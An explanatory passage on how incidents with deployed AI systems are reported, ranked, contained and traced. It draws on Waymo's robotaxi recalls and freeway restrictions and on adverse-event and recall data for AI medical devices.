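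NHTSA's investigation PE26001 began with a mandatory crash report. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping off their children. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency about the crash the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, the day the agency opened its investigation. Investigators are examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for the time and place, including its speed, and what it did after the impact.

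The difference arises because the crash rules require a company to report a collision with a pedestrian, but not a car passing a school bus without touching anyone. Waymo's own monitoring had detected a school-bus event on the same date as the one in Atlanta, but the crash rules did not require the company to tell anyone. A provider's own detection therefore needs an outside check, because it can miss events and the public may never hear about the ones it finds.

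A provider can also use an outside source to estimate how many incidents it misses. Suppose cameras on school buses record 20 illegal passes, and the provider's software flagged 12 of them. The software's detection rate is then about 60%. If it flagged 30 passes across the whole fleet, the true number is probably about 30 / 0.6, or 50. With only 20 camera recordings, the detection rate could plausibly be from 40% to 80%, and the total from about 38 to 75.

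This estimate assumes that the software is equally likely to flag a pass whether or not the cameras recorded it. If good daylight helps both the cameras and the software, the true detection rate is lower than 60% and the total is higher than 50.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

NHTSA collects crash reports under Standing General Order 2021-01, which applied to 106 named manufacturers and operators in May 2026. The current version, the third amendment, is dated 24 April 2025. NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep this version unchanged for now and that it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

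The order treats two kinds of technology differently. An *automated driving system*, such as Waymo's, does all the driving within its operating limits. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
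| Death, trip to hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report |
| Lesser damage, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
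| Near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

Companies must report the most serious crashes within days and the rest monthly. They must also report alleged crashes they hear about from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, without waiting to verify them. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but NHTSA replied that this would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency expects about 9,100 new reports a year, about 5,400 of them on automated driving systems.

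NHTSA leaves out near misses because collecting them would add to companies' workload, and light collisions because they seldom lead to an investigation. Both exclusions have a drawback for safety. A series of light rear-end collisions may be the first sign that a car is braking for no reason. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still. To find such a fault, it relies on the more severe crashes of this kind, complaints and media reports.

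The public data has other weaknesses. Companies do not report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a means of comparing companies. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, so when there is no report, an outsider cannot tell whether there were no crashes or the company failed to report them. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies confused the two kinds of technology, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

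Redactions also hide some of the information in crash records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on fatal crashes in which Tesla's systems were on, and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records. The data are good for alerting investigators to serious crashes but are a poor basis for judging which company's cars are safest.

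### The FDA's device reports

The FDA's equivalent is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report to it, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. Its rules cover some near misses, which the crash order does not. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

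Counts of reports about AI medical devices vary between studies. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* counted 943 from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489, all about 36 of the 691 devices studied. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found more than 1,460 from 2015 to 2024. In all three, malfunctions made up 91% to 94% of reports and injuries 6% to 9%.

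The totals differ partly because the studies cover different periods and devices. AI devices also have no product codes of their own, as *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* notes, and the FDA updates its list of AI devices irregularly, so researchers must match reports to devices themselves. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes this work as highly burdensome, because each regulator's database needs its own search strategy.

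Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter, account for 63% of the 943 reports. The study's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table attributes only 82% to the four most-reported types of device. Either way, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

Many reports contain too little information for an investigator to use. The table shows how often important facts were missing from the 943 reports and from reports on medical devices in general.

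| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Investigators need the date of an incident to tell which version of the software was running, and its location to check whether the fault affects one hospital or all of them.

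Completed fields can also mislead. According to the reports, neither of the two deaths among the 943 reports was related to the device. One "injury" involved a heart test that wrongly cleared a patient, and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. The study treats this as a misclassification, but a safety team should still want to know about it because the patient received a wrong result.

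Few reports mention the AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* identified at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Near misses are also rarely reported, despite the FDA's broader rule. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, only 4% of which described a near miss.

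Some faults cannot be detected from a report about one patient. Detecting poor calibration, for example, requires comparing predicted risks with outcomes across many patients.

### What recalls add

Companies recalled 39% of the AI devices that had adverse-event reports and 4% of those that had none, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. A report is therefore a useful warning, but 26 of the 40 recalled devices had none. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found the same pattern when they added safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had neither a report nor a notice. The researchers may have missed some reports filed under other names, but an empty record is weak evidence that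 a device is safe.

Even a report with little information may be worth following up. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with a report coded as "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, they estimated that the recall risk was about three times as high for devices with such a report, but they had too little data to be sure there was any difference.

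Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% began within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that took the 510(k) route. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time to recall was 458 days.

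Part of this pattern is an artefact, because a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated that companies recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. About 40% of the five-year risk falls in the first year, so hospitals should watch a new device most closely then. The study did not count software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so the number of corrections is probably higher.

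Like AMIA, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes that hospitals pool their data, and it would include malfunctions that harmed nobody. A hospital that sees one odd result could then learn whether others have seen it too. Because the scheme would be voluntary, manufacturers and hospitals would need enough reason to join.

### Why report counts are not failure rates

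The number of reports depends on how many failures occur and on how many of them people report:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Neither database records the number of uses, and the share of failures that get reported is usually unknown. Suppose two products are each used 10,000 times. The first fails 10 times and its users report 80% of the failures, which gives eight reports. The second fails 20 times and its users report 20%, which gives four. The second product fails twice as often but has half as many reports. A buyer who ranks products by their number of reports would favour companies whose failures are reported less often.

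The distortion can be large. Implantable defibrillators shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm but sometimes give a shock when none is needed. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* estimates from MAUDE data that reports of unnecessary shocks amounted to 3.5% of devices distributed for the type with a lead under the skin and 0.2% for the type with a lead through a vein. Trials and large registries had found comparable rates of unnecessary shocks for the two types. If those rates are equal, an unnecessary shock from the first type is more than 17 times as likely to lead to a report. One likely reason is that doctors are less sure how to handle problems with that type.

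A rise in reports can also mean better detection. Suppose a hospital's model makes 200 errors a month and staff report 20% of them, or 40. The hospital adds a reporting button to the screen, which raises the share reported to 50%, while a software fix cuts the errors to 160. Reports double to 80 although errors have fallen by a fifth. Publicity can also increase reporting, and *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists such "stimulated reporting" among MAUDE's biases.

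TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, is a harder case. The FDA had received eight reports about it in roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 by November 2025, according to Reuters. That is about nine times as many per year. At least 10 people were injured in the later period, and most of those reports alleged that the system had misjudged the position of the instruments. The system's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

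The reports cannot show whether the AI is to blame, because they do not include how many operations used TruDi or whether surgeons had become more likely to report problems. But the rise and the severity of the alleged injuries are enough to justify an investigation. Investigators could compare the position errors in recordings made before and after the change.

When reports rise, staff can often tell whether there are more incidents or just better detection. People report serious events more reliably than minor ones, so if only minor reports rise, better detection is more likely. A count that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, such as errors in a random sample of cases, is stronger evidence. Until someone has checked, it is safer to assume that incidents have increased.

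### Deciding what comes first

A safety team can rank reports with the following procedure:

1. **Confirm the event.** Save the logs and note the software version before anything overwrites them. Then check that the event happened and that the system was involved. If this takes time, continue with the other steps on the assumption that the report is true.
2. **Group it with similar events.** Merge duplicate reports, then search the logs for the same behaviour instead of waiting for more complaints.
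3. **Rate severity, exposure and likelihood of recurrence.** Severity is the worst plausible result if the event happens again, even if nobody was hurt this time. Exposure is the number of occasions on which it could happen again, and likelihood is the chance on each occasion.
4. **Set a deadline for the next decision.** Name the person who will decide and what they will decide. The investigation can continue after the deadline.

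Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest reviewing serious events in real time and the rest in periodic batches. They would escalate a case after a single very serious event, a repeated event, a rate above the agreed limit or an unexplained warning sign. They have not tested the scheme in practice, and each hospital would have to set its own limits.

Suppose a hospital receives two reports on the same morning. In the first, software that forwards heart alarms to nurses' phones failed to send one for a dangerous rhythm, but a passing nurse saw the bedside monitor and the patient was unharmed. In the second, a false sepsis warning led to an extra blood test, which left the patient with a painful bruise. MAUDE contains two reports of failures similar to the first in a real monitoring product, neither of which led to severe harm. The numbers below are illustrative.

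| | Missing alarm (near miss) | Bruise (minor injury) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The log shows an alarm at the bedside but no message | The patient's record shows the warning, the test and the bruise |
| Similar events | Three more in the past month, all since a software update | Seven more in the past month |
| Severity if repeated | Death | A bruise that heals in days |
| Exposure | 200 alarms for dangerous rhythms a month | 400 extra blood tests a month |
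| Likelihood | 4 in 200, or 2% | 8 in 400, or 2% |
| Next decision | Within the hour: whether to post staff at the monitors | At the monthly review: whether to change the warning threshold |

The missing alarms should rank above the bruises, even though they have so far been near misses and the bruises account for eight injuries. If one missing alarm in 20 leads to a death because nobody is passing, four a month will cause 0.2 deaths a month, or one every five months. The figure of one in 20 is a guess, but even at one in 200 the fault would kill a patient about every four years, which is enough to keep it first. The same calculation helps to set the deadline. At one in 20, leaving the alarm fault until a meeting a month away would mean accepting a risk of about 0.2 deaths, compared with less than 0.01 if the hospital acts the same day.

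## Limiting harm before the cause is known

If a hospital's software stops forwarding some heart alarms, the hospital can post nurses at the bedside monitors within the hour, even if engineers need weeks to find the error. This is an example of *containment*. Containment usually gives some of the system's work to a *fallback*, the simpler system, manual procedure or person that takes over when the learned system stops. The fallback makes mistakes too, so the team has to compare its errors with those of the faulty system.

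### Options from mildest to strongest

The times in this table are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

| Option | Speed | Cost | What to prepare | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added human review | Hours | Staff time on every case | Spare reviewers with access to the original data | Reviewers tire, or accept the system's wrong answer |
| Narrower operating limits | Minutes to a day | No service in the excluded conditions | Separate controls for each place, device or type of road | The fault also occurs inside the new limits |
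| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | Loss of every improvement since then | A stored copy that staff have tested with current data | The old version has the same fault, or a different one |
| Suspension at one site | Minutes to hours | The fallback's errors and delays at that site | A fallback that staff have practised | Other sites have the same fault |
| Suspension everywhere | Minutes if the provider can do it remotely, days if each deployer has to act | The fallback's errors and delays at every site | A remote off switch and a current contact for every deployer | The fallback cannot handle the workload |

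Extra human review keeps the service running, but it works only if a person can recognise the error in the time available. It also adds to staff workload. If radiologists spent three minutes rechecking each of the 2,000 weekly scans in the earlier chest-scan example, they would need 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time posts. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the remote assistant in Michigan did when answering a Waymo car's query about a school bus.

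For a driverless car, the equivalent is a safety driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, required one when it reinstated the robotaxi company Pony.ai's permit in 2022, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly. The DMV later suspended the permit again over violations involving the safety drivers.

Narrower limits are often the least disruptive option, but only if engineers have built the system so that staff can switch off part of it. California now requires this ability for driverless fleets. Emergency officials can electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company could not comply if it needed a software release to change its cars' boundaries.

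Returning to an earlier version is most promising when the fault began with an update, as Waymo's school-bus fault did in August 2025. The previous release did not have the new predictions that exposed the weakness, but it also lacked any safety corrections that came with them. Returning to an earlier version does not help when the fault arose because something outside the system changed. An earlier copy of the Mayo Clinic's palliative-care model would have ignored the new troponin code just as the current one did.

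Suspending a system at one site suits a local problem. The University of Michigan did this when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. Waymo took its cars off the road in San Francisco during a blackout that disabled traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The deployer should tell the provider at once, because only the provider can easily check whether other sites have the same fault.

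A provider that suspends a system everywhere can create a new hazard if its customers aren't ready. A radiology department that gets no warning has no chance to call in extra staff. Self-driving cars that are already moving also need a safe way to stop.

### Comparing the fault with the fallback

Suppose a hospital group has six similar scanners and a triage tool that moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologists' queue. After a change to one scanner, the tool starts to miss bleeds on that scanner's images. The table shows how many more bleeds are treated too late or not at all than when the tool works properly. The figures are invented.

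| Choice | Extra missed cases a week | Over a three-week investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool on | 4 | 12 |
| Switch it off on every scanner | 6 | 18 |
| Disable it on the affected scanner only | 1 | 3 |

Without the tool, radiologists read scans in order of arrival and miss one extra case a week per scanner. The faulty tool misses four a week on the affected scanner and none on the others. Switching it off on all six scanners would therefore harm two more patients a week than doing nothing, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Disabling it only on the affected scanner would reduce the extra misses from four a week to one.

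The hospital can fill in the last two rows only if it already knows how well its radiologists perform without the tool. If it assumed they did just as well without it, the hospital would switch the tool off everywhere and make matters worse. It has no time to measure their unaided performance during an emergency, because another four cases would be missed each week it spent measuring.

A rough figure is often enough. Disabling the tool on one scanner is better than leaving it on as long as manual work there adds fewer than four misses, four times the estimate. The choice between leaving the tool on and switching it off everywhere is more sensitive to the estimate. If radiologists working without the tool missed only three extra cases a week in total, switching it off everywhere would be better than leaving it on.

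Records from before the hospital bought the tool are a starting point, but workloads may have grown since, and radiologists may have lost the habit of scanning the queue for urgent cases. Short scheduled periods without the tool give a current figure and keep staff in practice. They also put some patients at risk, so the hospital should have extra radiologists on duty then.

Partial containment depends on correctly identifying which scanners are affected. If two more scanners had the same fault, disabling the tool on only the first would leave 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 extra misses a week, and switching it off everywhere would be better. Staff should therefore check a sample of recent images from the other five scanners on the same day.

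### Who can suspend a system, and on what evidence

The hospital can make the triage comparison without knowing why the tool fails. It needs only a rough estimate of the harm each option would cause, which it can make from the events so far. Finding the root cause would help it draw the boundary and design a repair, but patients remain exposed while engineers look for it. Waiting may lead to a death, which is irreversible, while staff can lift a suspension that turns out to be unnecessary.

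The evidence needed to suspend a system should depend on how good the fallback is. If the fallback is nearly as good as the system, one credible report of a dangerous failure is enough. If the fallback is much worse, as in the triage example, the team should look for a narrower measure before suspending the whole system.

Someone with authority to act has to be on duty whenever the system is running. In a hospital, this could be the senior radiologist on the shift, who should be able to disable the tool in the department without asking the provider or waiting for a committee. The purchase contract should allow this without penalty. At the provider, a duty safety officer needs the power to disable the system across the whole fleet or customer base. It makes sense to let one person stop a system but require a second person, with no stake in the service's revenue, to agree before it restarts.

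At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee restricts operations and the Safety Board decides on recalls, so a restriction can start well before the company has settled whether there is a defect in the legal sense. In May 2026 the committee restricted freeway driving 20 days before the board decided on a recall.

A company loses money when it suspends a service, so an outside body also needs the power to intervene. That body should be able to restrict a service as well as suspend it. In August 2023, Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency responders, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could formally respond only by suspending or revoking the company's permit, according to the California State Assembly, and it held back from stopping Cruise's operations entirely. By November 2026, the DMV could bar Waymo from freeways while letting the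 rest of its service continue.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its service the same day when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. The new weather limits and map changes applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles.

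The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed its report on 6 May, 16 days after the event. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the permanent one. If Waymo had waited for the permanent remedy before acting, its cars would have spent more than two weeks on roads where they might drive into deep water.

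Waymo could start the restriction so quickly because it kept the cars away from places where the fault could matter, without requiring the software to behave any better. But it depended on Waymo predicting where water would collect, and a burst pipe or a blocked drain can flood a road where no flooding was forecast. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, lists flooding, school buses and freeway construction zones as three problems for which Waymo applied a quick fix and then had further incidents.

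### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice, in April and May 2026, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each restriction. The spring entries in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn event counts come from Waymo's November filing, which Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

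| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved how it identified and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | 19 May: freeway restrictions until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes |
| June | | 8 June: recall decision; 16 June: first cars receive new software; 25 June: freeway service starts to resume |
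| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | 6 November: a change to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | 11 November: California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways; 19 November: Waymo files a new recall |

In Phoenix, the cars had driven past signs marking the entrance ramps as closed. One event occurred on 11 April and five on 19 April, and the Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started an urgent review, and been ready to stand down, after the first event. The filing does not show when Waymo learned of that event. If Waymo knew that day, it could have kept cars away from ramps with planned closures, an easy precaution that might have prevented the other five events.

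The Bay Area cars, by contrast, were already on the freeway and entered the construction zone by driving between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures, which was part of the response to the Phoenix events, would not necessarily stop a car from driving between the cones.

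One passenger wrote that the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, according to SFist (2026). Waymo said it had paused freeway service to work "recent technical learnings" into its software, and did not mention a specific incident. The recall filing later showed that seven cars had been involved. eWeek reported that Waymo also said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators.

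The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began to resume freeway service nine days after the first cars received the software and four days before the last ones did. The filing does not describe the evidence Waymo based its decision to resume on.

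By the autumn, the cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo's first response, a change made on 6 November, was again partial. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's account of the three entries that followed. These appear to be the entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that the DMV cited in its order. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, which would put them before the change. The filing's date of 9 November is more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* of 17 November places them in the previous week.

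The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway but allows rides on surface streets. Besides the Burlingame entries, the DMV cited a car that appeared to try to get past police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

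Waymo's 19 November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As with the flooded road, the recall began without a final remedy, and the ban on freeway driving serves as the interim remedy. On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall over police officers' hand signals, for which it had already finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

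### How Waymo and the regulator see it

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and had done so again despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events.

Waymo stresses that the autumn closed-lane events involved no injuries or collisions. It said they arose in unusual circumstances and called the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. It also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

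Both accounts can be true, because a fleet with few crashes overall can still be dangerous in one situation. But the absence of collisions in 11 such entries is weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of leading to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. The people most at risk are road workers, who have no say in whether a driverless car comes past. The DMV's decision to stop freeway driving but not the whole service was therefore reasonable on the evidence it had.

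A freeway ban makes trips longer, and the cars encounter more pedestrians, cyclists and school buses on surface streets. Neither side has published a comparison of the risks on surface streets and freeways. Waymo would need one to know how much safety the ban adds, just as the hospital needed to know how its radiologists performed without the triage tool.

Koopman concludes from the spring events that narrow operating restrictions are generally hard to get right because unexpected situations keep arising. The freeway case supports this for restrictions that depend on finding the hazard. To keep a car away from closed lanes, Waymo has to know where every closed lane is, and the fault was partly a failure to recognise them. A ban on freeways is much easier to enforce because freeways are mapped and their locations are fixed. When a team doubts that it can locate a hazard reliably, it should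 restrict the type of road or device instead, even though this reduces service more.

### What to show before lifting a restriction

Before freeway service can resume in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will decide after reviewing the evidence. These conditions sensibly cover more than closed lanes, since the car on Interstate 280 had trouble with police vehicles. They include no required number of tests or acceptable failure rate, and Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. Waymo chose to pause service outside California, so it can end that pause without the DMV's agreement.

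The history of the case suggests Waymo should show that its correction works for every known way into a closed lane, including ramps, gaps between cones and closures that are not on any map. The evidence should include tests on real freeways that involve enough encounters with closed lanes to be statistically convincing. According to Potter, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane.

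Service should then return in stages, for example with a few cars in one city, so that a remaining fault affects fewer people. During this period, staff should check road agencies' cameras or reports from construction crews as well as the cars' logs, because the logs may omit closed lanes that the cars did not recognise.

The plan for lifting a restriction should also state which events would reinstate it. Waymo could have decided in June that one confirmed entry into a closed lane would halt freeway driving until staff had reviewed the entry. Under that rule, the first of the eight autumn events would have halted freeway driving, which might have prevented the other ten entries.

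## Finding the cause, repairing it and checking the repair

A restriction keeps people away from a fault without removing it. Engineers still have to find the cause, correct it without breaking anything else, and check the correction in real use. Waymo found a cause of its school-bus violations within weeks and released new software in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the repair had worked.

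### From the August release to the recall query

The last column shows how many times Austin's school district had recorded a Waymo car illegally passing one of its buses since the school year began in August 2025.

| Date | Event | Austin's count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a release that changes how the software predicts other road users' intentions; it reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September | |
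| 22 September | First event that Waymo later linked to the fault | |
| 29 October | The district's lawyers ask Waymo to act | 12 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a *hotfix*, a repair outside the normal release schedule | |
| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages | |
| 20 November | The district demands a halt during school-bus hours | 19 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall, which it files on 10 December | 20 |
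| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer | 24 |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an inquiry | |
| 3 March | The NTSB publishes its preliminary account | 25 |
| 25 March | Another car passes a loading bus in Austin | |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall was adequate | |

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November, the day the rollout began, that it had made "certain software updates". The school district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations had occurred since that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

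Those five violations do not show that the hotfix had failed. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the 19 violations to 14 November, which was three days before the last cars received the hotfix. Waymo could have prevented some of the confusion by telling the district what share of its cars had it.

At a meeting in November, Waymo's representatives initially rejected the district's view that the cars were a threat to students, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026). On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it had stopped service during those hours, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school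 buses improperly. The company still declined to suspend service because it believed the November update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

The violations continued. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December (quoted in The Truth About Cars, *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*). Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," its transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The law firm Reyes Law lists incidents on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

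The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. In its account of 12 January, four human-driven cars passed the bus before the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car behind the Waymo followed it past the bus. The NTSB later added the 25 March incident to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### What an investigator needs on record

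Investigators can explain an event only if somebody has saved the right data. *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, which NHTSA sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, is a good guide to what a provider should be able to produce.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact software and hardware version | Rerun the same system |
| Time and GPS position | Match the event with other cameras |
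| Video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it | See what was visible to the car |
| The car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed, synchronised with the video | Find which component went wrong first |
| Time and video of any remote assistance | Separate human errors from software errors |
| Whether the car was within its operating limits or in a degraded state | Check the assumptions of the safety case |
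| How the company learned of the event | Find gaps in its monitoring |

NHTSA also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. For every relevant change to the system since March 2020, it asked for the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and the cars that received the change.

Engineers can rarely reconstruct these records later. If the log contains only the final decision to proceed, they cannot tell whether the car missed the stop arm or detected it and drove on. Storing all sensor data from thousands of cars is expensive, so a provider may keep a short rolling recording and save it permanently only after a trigger such as hard braking. A car that passes a bus smoothly may not set off a trigger, and the citation may arrive after the recording has been overwritten. Every encounter with a loading school bus should therefore trigger a permanent save.

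A hospital has to store a model's inputs exactly as the model received them, including any missing values. Laboratories correct and complete their results later, so a model that missed a case of sepsis because a blood test was late may produce the right score when engineers rerun it on the completed record. The hospital also needs the model file, the code that prepares the inputs, the alert threshold, and a log of what staff saw and did.

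### Tracing the fault

An investigation can follow these steps:

1. **Preserve** the logs and a working copy of the exact version involved.
2. **Replay** the recorded inputs through that version and confirm that the error occurs again.
3. **Compare versions** by running the same inputs through earlier releases.
4. **Search** the fleet's or hospital's records for similar behaviour, whatever its cause.
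5. **Substitute** a correct value for one component at a time and see whether the error disappears.

If the error does not recur in replay, it may depend on timing, random variation or something missing from the log. Replay is also reliable only until the software acts differently from how it did in the recording. For example, if the car drove on in the recording but the software keeps the car stationary in replay, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen, and engineers need to simulate how other road users would have reacted.

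Engineers can quickly find the change that caused a fault by repeatedly halving the list of possible changes. If 64 changes separate a good release from a bad one, they test a version with half of them, keep whichever half contains the fault and repeat. Six tests isolate a single change, provided that one change is enough to cause the fault and the changes can work separately. A retrained model counts as one change because engineers cannot install only part of it.

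For the school-bus fault, this search would have led to the new predictions in the August release. But Waymo also needed to fix the older priority rule, which it did by putting staying still ahead of making way. If it had only restored the old predictions, the weakness in that rule would have remained, and a later update could have exposed it again.

Substitution shows which parts contributed:

| Suspected part | Test | In the school-bus case |
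|---|---|---|
| Input data | Supply a cleaner or corrected input | Give the software a clear view of the stop arm |
| Model | Replace its output with the truth | Tell the software that the car is not in the bus's way |
| Surrounding software | Keep the model's output but change the rule that uses it | Give staying still priority over making way |
| People | Replace a person's answer with the correct one | Change the assistant's "No" to "Yes" |

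Several substitutions may each prevent the error, so engineers may have a choice of repairs. The search seldom ends with finding that a person made a mistake. For the January incident, investigators would want to know how clearly the assistant could see the stop arms, how much time they had, and whether seeing other cars pass the bus influenced their answer.

The search for similar cases should start from a broad definition. NHTSA defined the behaviour as passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is extended, or while it is preparing to load or finishing. Waymo's recall covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then drove on too early. The videos and reports show a wider range of behaviour:

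| What the car did | Possible cause | Would the new priority help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, then drove on with the arm still out | It judged that it was in the bus's way | Yes |
| Passed the first stop arm, then stopped beside the bus | It recognised the signals too late | No |
| Passed without stopping | It did not recognise the signals | No |
| Drove around a bus in Atlanta | Waymo says the lights and stop sign were not visible | No |
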